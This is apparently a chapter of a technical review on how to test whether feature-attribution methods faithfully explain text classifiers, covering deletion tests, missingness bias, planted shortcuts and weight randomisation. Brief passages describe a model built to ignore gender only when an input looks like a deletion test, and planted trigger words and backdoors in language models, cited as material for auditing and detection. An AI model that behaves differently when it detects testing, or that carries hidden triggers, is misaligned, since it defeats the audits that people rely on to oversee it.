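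This kind of redundancy can hide a correct rule. In the first classifier, the rule "'great' means positive" has no exceptions, and adding "great" to a text that contains neither "great" nor "superb" raises the probability by 0.90. But if 80% of the reviews that contain "great" also contain "superb", deleting "great" lowers the probability by only 0.18 on average, so a tester who relied on deletion alone would wrongly conclude that the word has little effect.

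One repair is to delete words together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A review of 160 words has 12,720 pairs and 669,920 triples, so in practice the tester needs a hypothesis about which words can replace each other. Another repair, which takes fewer tests, is to measure every word's importance again after each deletion. Once "great" is gone, the output depends on "superb", and the next round of measurements shows this. However, in the full text, deleting "great" changes the output no more than deleting "cast" does, so single deletions don't show which word to delete first.

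### Why the measures disagree

Shanklin and colleagues prove that standard measures can rank explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four features, which can stand for four words, A to D. The full text scores 20, and deleting A lowers the score by 12, B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1. Besides sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the proof uses a third measure, infidelity, which is the average squared error when attributions are used to predict how far the score will fall as words are removed. In this example, infidelity is computed by removing one word at a time, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two words with the highest attributions.

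| Attributions for A, B, C, D | Top two words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation first. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of deleting any single word, yet it ranks last on the other two measures because A contributes mainly in combination with other words. Deleting A from the full text lowers the score by 12 points, but A and B on their own score only 1. Adding a word never lowers the score in this example, so the reversals don't depend on strange behaviour. The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how often they occur in trained classifiers.

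Shanklin and colleagues describe any measure of this type by three choices:

- The comparisons are the altered texts on which the model runs.
- The assessment is what counts in the explanation's favour on each of them, such as a large fall or a small one.
- The aggregation is how the results combine into one number, usually by averaging.

They put eight existing measures into this form. For example, comprehensiveness for one set of words and its average over several explanation lengths share an assessment but make different comparisons. On this account, the measures capture different things, rather than the same thing more or less well. A list of words can mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it, and the right measure depends on which meaning is intended.

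Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send to applicants they turn down, stating the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the score against an applicant, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values assign 2 points to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would remove the full 4 points. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. But changing one factor at a time isn't always better. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to have any effect, as with "great" and "superb".

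This is a good reason to choose a measure that fits the claim. But someone who chooses the measure after seeing the results can often find one that supports the explanation, so the claim should be fixed before the test. Testing whether "great" is enough for a positive label means keeping that word and varying the rest, while testing whether the label depends on "great" means removing it.

### Why a gap is not neutral

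In the toy classifier from earlier sections, a blank has the value 0, so deleting a word only removes its evidence. In a trained network, deletion can have other effects. If the tester replaces the word with a placeholder, the placeholder has its own vector, which goes through the same calculations as any other word's. If the tester closes the gap, the remaining words move to new positions and often form an unnatural sentence. Ordinary training data contains few such texts, so the network may not learn to respond to them sensibly.

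In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) tested a sentiment classifier on the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words". They masked the words in order of importance, replacing each with a placeholder for unknown words. They ranked the words using integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients between an empty input and the real one. They repeated the test with the words deleted instead of masked.

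| Words removed so far | Probability of "positive", words masked | Probability of "positive", words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| "beautiful" | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| also "images" | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| also "solemn" | 71.7% | 88.0% |
| also "The" | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| also "and" | 94.8% | 94.6% |

Masking "The" and "and" raised the probability by 23 points, almost as much as masking the three content words had lowered it, but "The" and "and" are clearly not strong evidence for a negative review. The last row also shows that sufficiency can mislead. With only "words" left, the classifier is still 94.6% sure that the review is positive, so an explanation that names "words" would have a near-perfect sufficiency of 0.045, only because the classifier happens to favour "positive" when almost every word is masked.

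Crothers and colleagues also compared the networks' internal vectors for masked and unmasked texts. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where their sentences averaged about 12 tokens, masking just two important tokens moved the vectors far from those of ordinary sentences. This fits the view that masked texts are unlike the networks' training data, but it is weak evidence on its own, because losing two of 12 tokens should change a sentence's vector anyway.

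Researchers have known about the problem for years. Crothers and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Feng and others repeatedly removed the least important word from a text until the remainder made no sense to human readers. Hase and others devoted a 2021 paper to out-of-distribution inputs. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) reports that Hase's team trained classifiers to cope with a fixed number of masked words, and extends the idea to any number.

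Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, warn that developers can also exploit a model's behaviour on unnatural texts to hide its use of attributes such as race or gender. The model could decide real cases by gender but ignore gender whenever an input looks like part of a deletion test.

### Correcting the output

Sridhar and colleagues study missingness bias, a systematic shift towards one label when parts of the input are missing. In one of their examples, an image classifier detects a brain tumour in a scan but answers "healthy" after they black out irrelevant areas, although the tumour is still visible. The measure they use compares q(y), the share of altered inputs that get label y, with p(y), the share of complete inputs that get it:

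missingness bias = Σ q(y)·log[q(y)/p(y)]

The sum runs over all labels. If the classifier labels half of the complete reviews positive but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.37 with natural logarithms. It is 0 if masking doesn't change the share of reviews given each label.

The measure can miss serious problems. If masking flips as many labels from positive to negative as from negative to positive, the bias is 0 no matter how many labels have changed. The measure can also count sensible behaviour as bias. When a single insult makes a comment toxic, a good classifier should label fewer comments toxic after they lose half their words at random.

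Sridhar and colleagues' correction, MCal, adjusts the classifier's logits without changing the classifier itself. If z is the vector of logits for a text with parts missing, the corrected logits are Wz + b, where W is a small matrix and b is a vector of constants. They train W and b so that the corrected output matches the label the classifier gave the complete text. With two labels, W and b contain only six numbers in total. They recommend a separate correction for each proportion of missing text, because the bias changes with that proportion.

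The MCal paper tests the method on medical images, tables of patient data and medical exam questions. For the questions, it replaces up to 90% of the words given to the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It reports that MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the model did. LIME and Shapley explanations also improved, but the paper shows this only on brain scans, so it is only indirect evidence about text.

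MCal takes little compute, but it applies the same correction to any two texts with the same logits, even if deletion removed important evidence from one and only disrupted the network's processing of the other. Its training target is also poorly suited to a test of dependence, because it is always the original label, even when the missing words were the reason for that label and the output ought to change. The damage is limited because MCal has only six numbers to adjust, which can do little more than shift and rescale the logits. A more powerful correction might learn to restore the original label and so hide the dependence that the test is meant to detect.

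### Keeping the same amount of text

Some tests avoid all-or-nothing deletion by using each word's attribution score as the probability of keeping it. A word with a score of 0.8 stays in 80% of random copies of the text, and the test replaces its vector with zeros in the rest. Soft sufficiency is 1 if the copies leave the output unchanged and 0 if they change it as much as blanking the whole text, so higher is better here.

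Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text, which helps to preserve the output even if the scores are poor. Their repair raises all the scores for a text to the same power, chosen to make the average equal a target, so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. With a target of 0.5, for example, the scores 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04 are replaced by their square roots, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The average rises from 0.31 to 0.5, and the ranking stays the same. They repeat the test for 19 targets from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve. With 15 random copies per target, each measure takes 285 runs per text.

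The table shows some of Huang and Chan's results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on IMDB film reviews. Value Zeroing measures the effect of setting a word's internal vector to zero. Grad-ELLM, their own method, combines gradients with attention. The two score columns use different scales, so only the order within each column matters.

| Attribution method | Average number of words kept before the repair | Soft sufficiency before | Soft sufficiency after |
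|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Before the repair, random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM. Afterwards they came last, and Value Zeroing rose from last to second. The old ranking mostly reflected how much text each method kept.

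The repair works less well for the soft version of comprehensiveness, which removes the important words. On short film-review sentences, random scores came second among nine methods with Llama and first with a Mistral model. Most methods beat random scores only at targets above 50%, and Huang and Chan can't say whether this is because the models need more context or because the methods rank the words badly.

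Another result suggests that the altered texts are still unnatural. The soft version of comprehensiveness is 1 when removing the important words changes the output as much as blanking the whole text. Llama's scores on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions ranged from 1.56 to 2.40. Removing part of the input therefore changed the output more than removing all of it, which is hard to explain if removal only takes away information. These inflated scores also affect the overall ranking, since Grad-ELLM has the highest average for Llama over five datasets, but without BoolQ its average is slightly below those of attention and Value Zeroing.

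### Retraining after removal

Another repair is to make the altered texts familiar to the model by training on them. In 2019, Hooker and others proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which masks the supposedly important words throughout the training data and trains a new model on what is left. If the new model is less accurate than one trained with random words masked, the supposedly important words were useful.

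ROAR trains a new model on the masked text. This model is never tested on a kind of text it didn't see in training, but it is not the model that the explanation describes. Suppose a classifier relies only on "great" and ignores "superb", although nearly every positive review contains both. The correct explanation names "great". When ROAR masks that word, the new model learns to use "superb" and is just as accurate as before, so the test rejects a correct explanation. ROAR shows whether the data contain other evidence for the label, not whether the original network used that evidence.

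Madsen and colleagues also point out that retraining takes a lot of compute and that the masks can leak the correct label. For example, if a method tends to select early words in positive reviews and late words in negative ones, the new model can learn the label from the position of the gaps. Its accuracy then stays high even if the method has found all the important words. An improved version, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the importance scores after each round of masking, which helps with redundant words, but it still evaluates a series of new models.

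### Training the classifier to expect gaps

Madsen and colleagues prepare RoBERTa for deletion tests while fine-tuning it for a task. They leave half of each training batch unchanged. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. They then run the deletion tests on the same network that classifies complete texts, so the tests apply to the model in use.

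They tried this on 16 datasets. The training did not reduce accuracy on complete texts overall, and it improved accuracy on fully masked ones. A text with every word masked contains no evidence except its length, so a sensible classifier should do at least as well as one that always gives the most common label. Only the networks with masked training did. This is clear evidence that ordinary classifiers don't treat masks as missing information.

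A classifier trained on randomly masked texts may still mishandle a text whose important words are all masked. Madsen and colleagues therefore ran a statistical test that compares the network's internal vectors for such texts with its vectors for randomly masked validation texts. After masked training, the test detected no difference in most cases, but it did detect one for a few datasets when every word was masked. As they point out, such a test can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that inputs are familiar.

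One deletion test scores an explanation method by masking the words it ranks highest, recomputing the ranking and repeating until no words are left. The score is the area between two curves of accuracy against the share of masked words, one for the method and one for random masking. The table gives this area in percent for RoBERTa-base on film-review sentences and on bAbI-2, an artificial question-answering task. Signed methods rank the words that support the prediction highest, while unsigned methods rank highest the words with a strong effect in either direction.

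| Method | Film-review sentences | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Masking one word at a time, unsigned | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Masking one word at a time, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search for the best masking order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

On the film reviews, signed gradient × input did worse than random masking. The methods that themselves use masking did best, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to the classifier's familiarity with masks. But these methods also use the same operation as the test. Beam search even looks for the masking order that scores best on the test itself, so its high score mainly shows that the search succeeded.

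Comparing signed and unsigned methods also requires care. Signed methods can push a prediction to the wrong label, which lowers accuracy further than leaving the classifier without useful evidence. Madsen and colleagues let readers decide whether the comparison is fair. Signed scores suit word rules better because the rules specify a direction.

Masked training has several drawbacks. Networks needed up to about twice as many passes through the data, and on two artificial tasks the larger RoBERTa model sometimes failed to train. The method can't test a classifier that is already in use without replacing it, and the new classifier may rely on different words. Because "great" is often masked in training, a network that could have relied on it alone may learn to use "superb" as well. We could therefore explain the new classifier accurately and still learn little about the one it replaced.

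Masking a word also differs from leaving it out, even when the network was trained with masks. That training teaches the network what to predict when a position holds a word whose identity is hidden. Masking is therefore useful for testing whether a label depends on a particular word, but it can give a different result from a sentence that never contained the word.

Developers have begun to build masking into larger models from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs that learns by restoring masked tokens. The proportion of masked tokens varies from none to all during training, so the company argues that the model has learned what a position without information looks like and that removing words gives it familiar input by design. This is a reasonable expectation, but a classifier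 built on the model could lose the ability to handle masks if its further training used only complete texts.

### Letting the classifier see only the selected words

One can also avoid deletion tests by building a classifier that never sees the other words. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, call their version FRESH. It has three steps:

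1. Train a network on complete texts and compute an importance score for each word, using attention or gradients.
2. Keep a fixed share of each text, either the highest-scoring words or the consecutive passage with the highest total score.
3. Train a separate classifier on these selections alone, and use only selections when it classifies new texts.

Earlier systems trained the word selector and the classifier together. This is difficult because keeping or dropping a word is a yes-or-no choice, which ordinary gradient training can't adjust directly. Jain and colleagues report that training the two separately is simpler and gives better predictions than the joint systems they compared it with.

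The selected words are a faithful explanation in the sense that the final classifier had no other text to use. This holds even if the importance scores aren't faithful. A poor selection would still be an accurate record of the classifier's input, though it would probably lead to worse predictions.

The guarantee doesn't cover how the words were selected. The first network reads the complete text, so words that never reach the classifier can still determine the label. Suppose the selector passes on "good" from "good film" but "film" from "not good film". The classifier could learn that "film" alone means negative. It would have seen only "film", but the reason for the label would be "not". The selector in FRESH isn't trained to send such signals, so such a code is less likely than in a jointly trained system. But it still scores words with a network that has learned to predict the label, so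 its choices can carry information about that label. To check for this, one can change words outside the selection and see whether the selection or the label changes.

The selection also doesn't show how the classifier uses the words. Given "not" and "good", it might reverse the value of "good", recognize "not good" as a learned phrase, or add up two weights. Jain and colleagues use BERT-based classifiers for this step, which are as hard to understand as any other. Long texts also get long explanations. Their film reviews average 728 tokens and the system keeps 30% of each one, so a typical explanation has about 218 tokens. That rules out much of the text but is still far from a rule that a person could state.

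### Comparing different classifiers

Some researchers have used deletion scores to decide which of two classifiers is easier to interpret. Crothers and colleagues show why this doesn't work. They masked words in order of importance until the label changed, and defined the score as one minus the average share of words they had to mask. A high score means that masking a few words usually changes the label. They call this score fidelity, but it doesn't measure agreement between rules and a classifier. The table gives percentages, with BERT first and RoBERTa second. The F-score measures how well each classifier performs its task.

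| Dataset | F-score | Masking score | Texts whose label never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 91.0 / 92.0 | 49.1 / 45.5 | 35.0 / 35.5 |
| Wikipedia comments (toxic or not) | 90.3 / 90.7 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 9.0 / 86.0 |
| News-site comments (toxic or not) | 83.6 / 83.0 | 10.3 / 5.0 | 88.0 / 94.0 |
| Tweets on climate change | 65.0 / 74.6 | 67.8 / 72.2 | 5.5 / 14.0 |

BERT and RoBERTa classify the Wikipedia comments about equally well, but BERT's masking score is more than twice as high. About 91% of the comments in this dataset are inoffensive, and removing words from an inoffensive comment hardly ever makes it toxic. RoBERTa kept its label on 86% of the comments, however many words were missing. BERT changed its label on 91%. Unless the sample was very unlike the dataset, BERT must have called many inoffensive comments toxic after masking, and these mistakes raised its score.

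A high score on a deletion test can also be a sign that the classifier is easy to fool. In one of Crothers and colleagues' examples, a BERT classifier correctly labels a report about a Venezuelan "recall vote" as world news. Masking "vote" changes the label to business news, but so does replacing it with the near-synonym "election". The label does depend on "vote", so an explanation that names the word is right about this classifier. A better classifier would probably keep its label and get a lower score.

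Deletion-test scores aren't comparable even between classifiers of the same type. Crothers and colleagues cite earlier work in which near-identical networks that started training from different random values received very different scores. In their own experiments, they retrained classifiers on texts designed to fool them, then tested the classifiers on ordinary texts. BERT's score on the news-site comments rose from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on which attack had produced the training texts. On the film-review sentences, it stayed between 45.4 and 49.9.

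Crothers and colleagues therefore recommend using masking scores to compare explanations of one classifier, but not to compare different classifiers. Someone choosing between two classifiers can still test the same word rule on both by making edits that leave ordinary sentences, such as replacing "good" with "dull". Neither result then depends on how the classifier reacts to a blank.

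## Do explanation methods find a rule known to be in the model?

A deletion score is indirect evidence, because it also depends on how the classifier reacts to text with missing words. If we already knew which words decide the label, we could check directly whether an explanation names them. Researchers can get this knowledge by planting a rule in the training data and confirming that the classifier has learned it. Human annotators can't provide it, since they mark the words they would rely on themselves. Sarpong and Commey consider planted rules important for this reason.

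### How to plant a shortcut

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added tokens that never occurred in the original texts, such as "#0" and "#1". These tokens decided the label in one of three ways:

- Single token: "#0" anywhere in the text means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" decide the label only if another special token is also in the text.
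- Ordered pair: "#0" and "#1" both occur, and the one that comes first decides the label.

Real shortcuts can also depend on several words and their order. Bastings and colleagues cite evidence that when a film review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", classifiers largely ignore the rest of the review, even though "3" means little by itself.

The researchers made each planted example by taking a text from a real dataset, inserting the special tokens at random positions and assigning the label that the shortcut required, regardless of what the text said. These examples increased the training data by 20%. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so that one token alone would not reliably indicate the label.

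Planting a rule doesn't guarantee that the classifier learns it, which may be why DISCO failed to recover the phrases planted in SST-2. Bastings and colleagues checked whether their classifiers had learned the planted shortcuts. On new texts that all contained the shortcut, these classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50%, so the other words didn't help predict the labels. Planting the shortcuts lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

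This is strong evidence that the special tokens determine the label, but it is less clear that both tokens of a two-token shortcut matter. All the test texts for the context shortcut contain the context token, so a classifier that relied only on "#0" or "#1" would also score 100%. The single tokens in ordinary training texts make such a classifier less likely, but a test on texts with only one of the two tokens would have settled the question.

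### Which methods found the planted words?

Bastings and colleagues tested an LSTM and BERT on single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They measured precision, which for a shortcut of k tokens is the share of the k top-ranked tokens that were planted. If a shortcut has two tokens and only one ranks in the top two, precision is 50%.

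The gradient for each word is a list of numbers, which must be reduced to one score. The researchers tried both the length of the list (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and the mean of its entries. They also tested gradient × input, integrated gradients and LIME. The table shows precision in percent, averaged over the three datasets.

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order |
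|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 77 | 51 | 53 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Gradient, mean | 37 | 33 | 36 | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Gradient × input | 100 | 60 | 87 | 43 | 45 | 43 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zeros | 100 | 78 | 86 | 43 | 45 | 43 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from placeholders | 100 | 76 | 76 | 80 | 57 | 60 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 100 | 78 | 77 | 99 | 75 | 75 |

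Gradient length is the best method for BERT but among the worst for the LSTM. It found nearly every planted token in BERT but only about half of the two-token shortcuts in the LSTM. Gradient × input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because it has connections that carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, but they didn't test this.

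Small technical choices mattered as much as the choice of method. Replacing the length of the gradient with its mean lowered precision on BERT's single-token shortcuts from 99% to 41%, probably because positive and negative entries cancel. The list (3, −3), for example, has a length of 4.2 but a mean of 0. LIME needed many altered copies of long texts. On the toxicity data, its precision for BERT's single-token shortcut rose from 67% with 100 copies to 100% with 3,000.

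A method that finds single tokens may still miss pairs. On the IMDB reviews, gradient × input found the single token every time in the LSTM, but its precision fell to 35% for the context shortcut, which involves two tokens. A reader would have to read an average of 212 words in its ranking to find both tokens, compared with 161 in a random order.

Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient length for anyone who suspects that a simple combination of tokens determines BERT's labels. Their results come from one training run per classifier on English tasks with two labels. Gradient length is also never negative, so it can't show whether a word supports the label or counts against it. Even an explanation with a perfect score would not recover the full rule. For the ordered pair, it would highlight "#0" and "#1" but not show that their order matters. The reader would have to swap them and see whether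 the label changes.

### Later tests on larger models

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. They measured what share of the total attribution each method gave to the trigger. For the version of the model that responded most reliably, deleting one word at a time gave the trigger 100%, sampled Shapley values 67%, LIME 37%, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by a regression like LIME's) 13.5% and integrated gradients 4%.

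For a version of the model that responded less reliably to the trigger, no method gave the trigger more than 8%. This may be due to the model as much as the methods, since its response could also depend on other words. The experiment didn't include gradient length, so we can't tell whether the advice about BERT extends to this model.

Deleting one word at a time is less suitable when several words provide the same evidence. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested this case on models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Delaunay instructed the models to classify a routine patient note as needing immediate care if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet". Some rules required any one of two or three code words, and others required two together.

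In Delaunay's illustration, deleting one of two redundant signs of an emergency lowers the logit from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. When any one code word was enough to satisfy the rule, KernelSHAP identified the relationship between the words in 57.1% to 82.1% of cases using probabilities and 89.3% to 100% using logits. Using logits instead of probabilities made little difference when the rule required both words. The result supports measuring effects in logits, but the models were following a written instruction, and a rule learned from examples may be harder to find.

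Lee and colleagues also built small networks and set the weights by hand, so they knew the rule without having to verify it. With these networks, they found an error in a widely used software library. Its version of DeepLIFT, a method related to gradients, gave large scores to inputs that had no effect on the prediction. The error disappeared when they applied the method to logits and added the normalisation step that its inventors recommend. A bad explanation can therefore come from the software even if the method is sound.

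### What do the methods highlight when there is nothing to find?

Researchers can also test explanation methods on a task with no rule. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) generated 20-token texts and labelled them at random. One dataset contained only periods and commas, another mixed "table", "the" and periods, and in a third every text was a shuffled list of the same 20 punctuation marks. They trained BERT and a newer relative, ModernBERT, ten times on each dataset. As expected, the classifiers performed at chance on new texts.

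For each text, Kamp and colleagues recorded the token with the highest attribution. They measured how unevenly these top tokens were spread over the 20 positions and over the available tokens. The measure is 0 for an even spread and rises towards 1 as the top tokens become more concentrated. The table shows the average over the three datasets.

| Method | Position: BERT | Position: ModernBERT | Token: BERT | Token: ModernBERT |
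|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Gradient × input | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Plain gradients had the highest average bias in every column. ModernBERT usually had lower position bias than BERT but higher token bias. The bias also depended on the data. With plain gradients, ModernBERT's position bias was 0.66 on the periods and commas, where the first token often ranked highest, but 0.05 on the shuffled punctuation marks.

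Kamp and colleagues attribute the biases to the methods rather than the classifiers, but their experiment can't fully separate the two. Random labels ensure that the data contain no useful signal, but a trained network still computes some function of its input, and that function may respond most strongly to the first token. An explanation that highlights that token would then be faithful. The methods give different explanations of the same network, so they must account for part of the biases.

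A ranking always has a top word, even when no word matters much. On the shuffled punctuation marks, comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to 0 for every method, so neither removing the top token nor keeping only that token changed the probabilities much. These scores also didn't show the strong bias of plain gradients.

In a second experiment, the classifiers learned to recognise causal statements, with F-scores above 0.98. Each text had three sentences, all causal or all non-causal, and appeared in all six sentence orders. For BERT, the methods still chose the last sentence somewhat more often than the others, especially in non-causal texts. LIME's top words for BERT were mostly causal verbs such as "produce" and "influence". Integrated gradients on ModernBERT also picked out punctuation marks and topic words such as "climate".

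The methods that differed most from the others also tended to be the most biased, which Kamp and colleagues take as a hint that outlying explanations are less reliable. But this pattern partly follows from how they measured bias. If most methods are close to an even spread, a method far from the others will also be far from an even spread.

These preferences matter for word rules because many extraction methods collect the highest-scoring words from many texts. If an attribution method tends to give periods high scores, the extracted rules may include one about periods that is unrelated to the task. One precaution is to run the same extraction on classifiers trained with random labels and discount the words that also appear there. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a search for planted triggers in a model's weights that needed a similar correction. The same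 tokens largely stood out in two unrelated models without a trigger, with a correlation of 0.78. The search recovered the planted trigger only after comparing each token's score with its scores in several trigger-free models.

### Do explanations change with the weights?

Another check that needs no planted rule is to replace some or all of the learned weights with random ones and see whether the explanation changes. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, an explanation that stays the same is probably generic and carries little information about the model's reasoning. For example, a method that highlighted the rarest words in a text would give the same explanation for every classifier.

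Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, ran this check on four transformers and four datasets. Each classifier had a pre-trained encoder that turned text into vectors, and its last two layers turned those vectors into a label. They trained each classifier twice, starting those layers from different random weights. They made a third version by replacing the weights of those layers in the first trained classifier with random numbers.

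They compared the top quarter of tokens in each pair of explanations. Overlap is the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists of five tokens with four in common overlap by 4/6, or 67%, while two random lists would overlap by about 14%. The table shows the average overlap across the 16 combinations of transformer and dataset. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several noisy copies of the input.

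| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

The plain gradient's explanations for a trained classifier overlapped as much with those for a copy with its last two layers randomised as with those for another trained classifier. This counts against the method, because explanations that hardly change when those layers are randomised can't reflect what the layers had learned. KernelSHAP did much better, with the two overlaps differing by more than 10 percentage points in all 16 combinations.

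But the randomised classifier, which Zafar and colleagues call untrained, still had its encoder, and for some classifiers they had also trained the encoder's last two layers on the task. With BERT, it was right on only 21% of the SST-2 sentences, so swapping its two labels would have made it right on 79%. Since the labels are about equally common, it still separated positive from negative sentences fairly well, and some of the overlap may come from words that really affected both classifiers. Randomising the encoder as well would have been a stricter test.

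Even then, similarity can be hard to interpret. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites earlier work on images in which explanations of randomised networks remained deceptively similar because some of the input's structure survived the randomisation. Passing the check isn't enough either, since a method that generated random scores from the network's weights would pass without explaining anything.

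In a deletion test, explanations of the randomised classifiers did better than random rankings. On SST-2 with BERT, masking words in KernelSHAP's order changed the label after 26% of the tokens on average, compared with 49% in random order. Zafar and colleagues also count this as a failure, but that seems wrong, because a network with random weights still responds to some words more than others, and a faithful method should find those words. The result does show that a good deletion score is no evidence that the classifier learned anything sensible.

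The two trained classifiers gave the same label to 88% to 98% of texts. Zafar and colleagues treat them as almost functionally equivalent, so they expect the explanations to match. But as with the language models that Chlenski and colleagues compared, classifiers can give the same labels while relying on different words, and their explanations should then differ. To show that a method is at fault, one would have to show that the two classifiers also respond alike when the words change.

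The differences can be large. For a sentence that begins "at heart the movie is a deftly wrought suspense yarn", both classifiers predicted "positive". The plain gradient's top tokens included "substance" and "coloring" for one classifier and "heart" and "suspense" for the other, and the two sets of top tokens overlapped by only 20%. Whether the method or the classifiers caused this, a rule extracted from a trained classifier needs testing again after the classifier is retrained.

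### From planted shortcuts to learned rules

A planted shortcut is unusually easy to find because its tokens occur nowhere else, they always determine the label, and nothing else in the text predicts the label. In ordinary reviews, "dull" is only one of many overlapping signs of a negative opinion, and its effect depends on the words around it. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), which mainly studies how networks process shortcuts internally, criticises earlier planted-shortcut studies for covering only extreme cases and introduces milder ones.

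Gradient length found nearly every planted token in BERT, but Zafar and colleagues also used the length of plain gradients as scores and could hardly tell trained classifiers from randomised ones. Both results can be true, because a token that decides the label by itself may stand out clearly, while the ranking on ordinary text may depend mostly on what the encoder responds to, regardless of how the last layers use it. A near-perfect score on planted shortcuts therefore doesn't justify trusting the method's word rankings for ordinary reviews.

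Defenders of planted rules can reply that a method's failure to find one is still informative. If a method misses a word that decides the label every time, we have little reason to trust it on weaker and more complicated evidence. This is a strong argument against relying on gradient × input for BERT, for example. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that performance on their hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones, but argue that such networks are the only way to guarantee that a model behaves as expected.

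The reply has exceptions, because an artificial model can also be unusually hard to explain. Some of Lee and colleagues' hand-built networks contain inputs that cancel the effect of other inputs. Integrated gradients had an average squared error of 0.175 on these networks, compared with 0.060 on networks trained to do the same task. In the hand-built networks, the cancellation makes the gradients zero, so the canceling input and the input it cancels both get a score of zero. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many units, which makes it easier to detect.

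The most relevant test would use the same type of network and text as the classifier under study, with a planted rule similar to the one the method is supposed to find. To test a method meant to find negation, one could plant a token that reverses the effect of the next word, include some exceptions, and check whether the extracted rules include the reversal. If they only link the token to one label, the method has found the token but missed its effect on the next word.

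## What do recurrent sentiment classifiers compute?

Planting a rule in a classifier shows whether an explanation method can find it, but not which rules a classifier learns from ordinary reviews. To find out, we have to work out what the network does with each word and compare that with a word rule. Two studies of recurrent networks probably offer the most complete comparison of this kind: *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) and *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020). The networks are old and small by today's standards, which makes it easier to follow a word's effect from the moment the network reads it to the final logit.

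### A line of nearly stable states

Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network on Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Three kinds, including the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), have gates that control what the network keeps from one word to the next. The fourth, the vanilla network, has no gates.

Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp. Each of its hidden states is a point in a space with many dimensions, but on 1,000 test reviews, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation among these states. The states of an untrained LSTM varied in many more directions.

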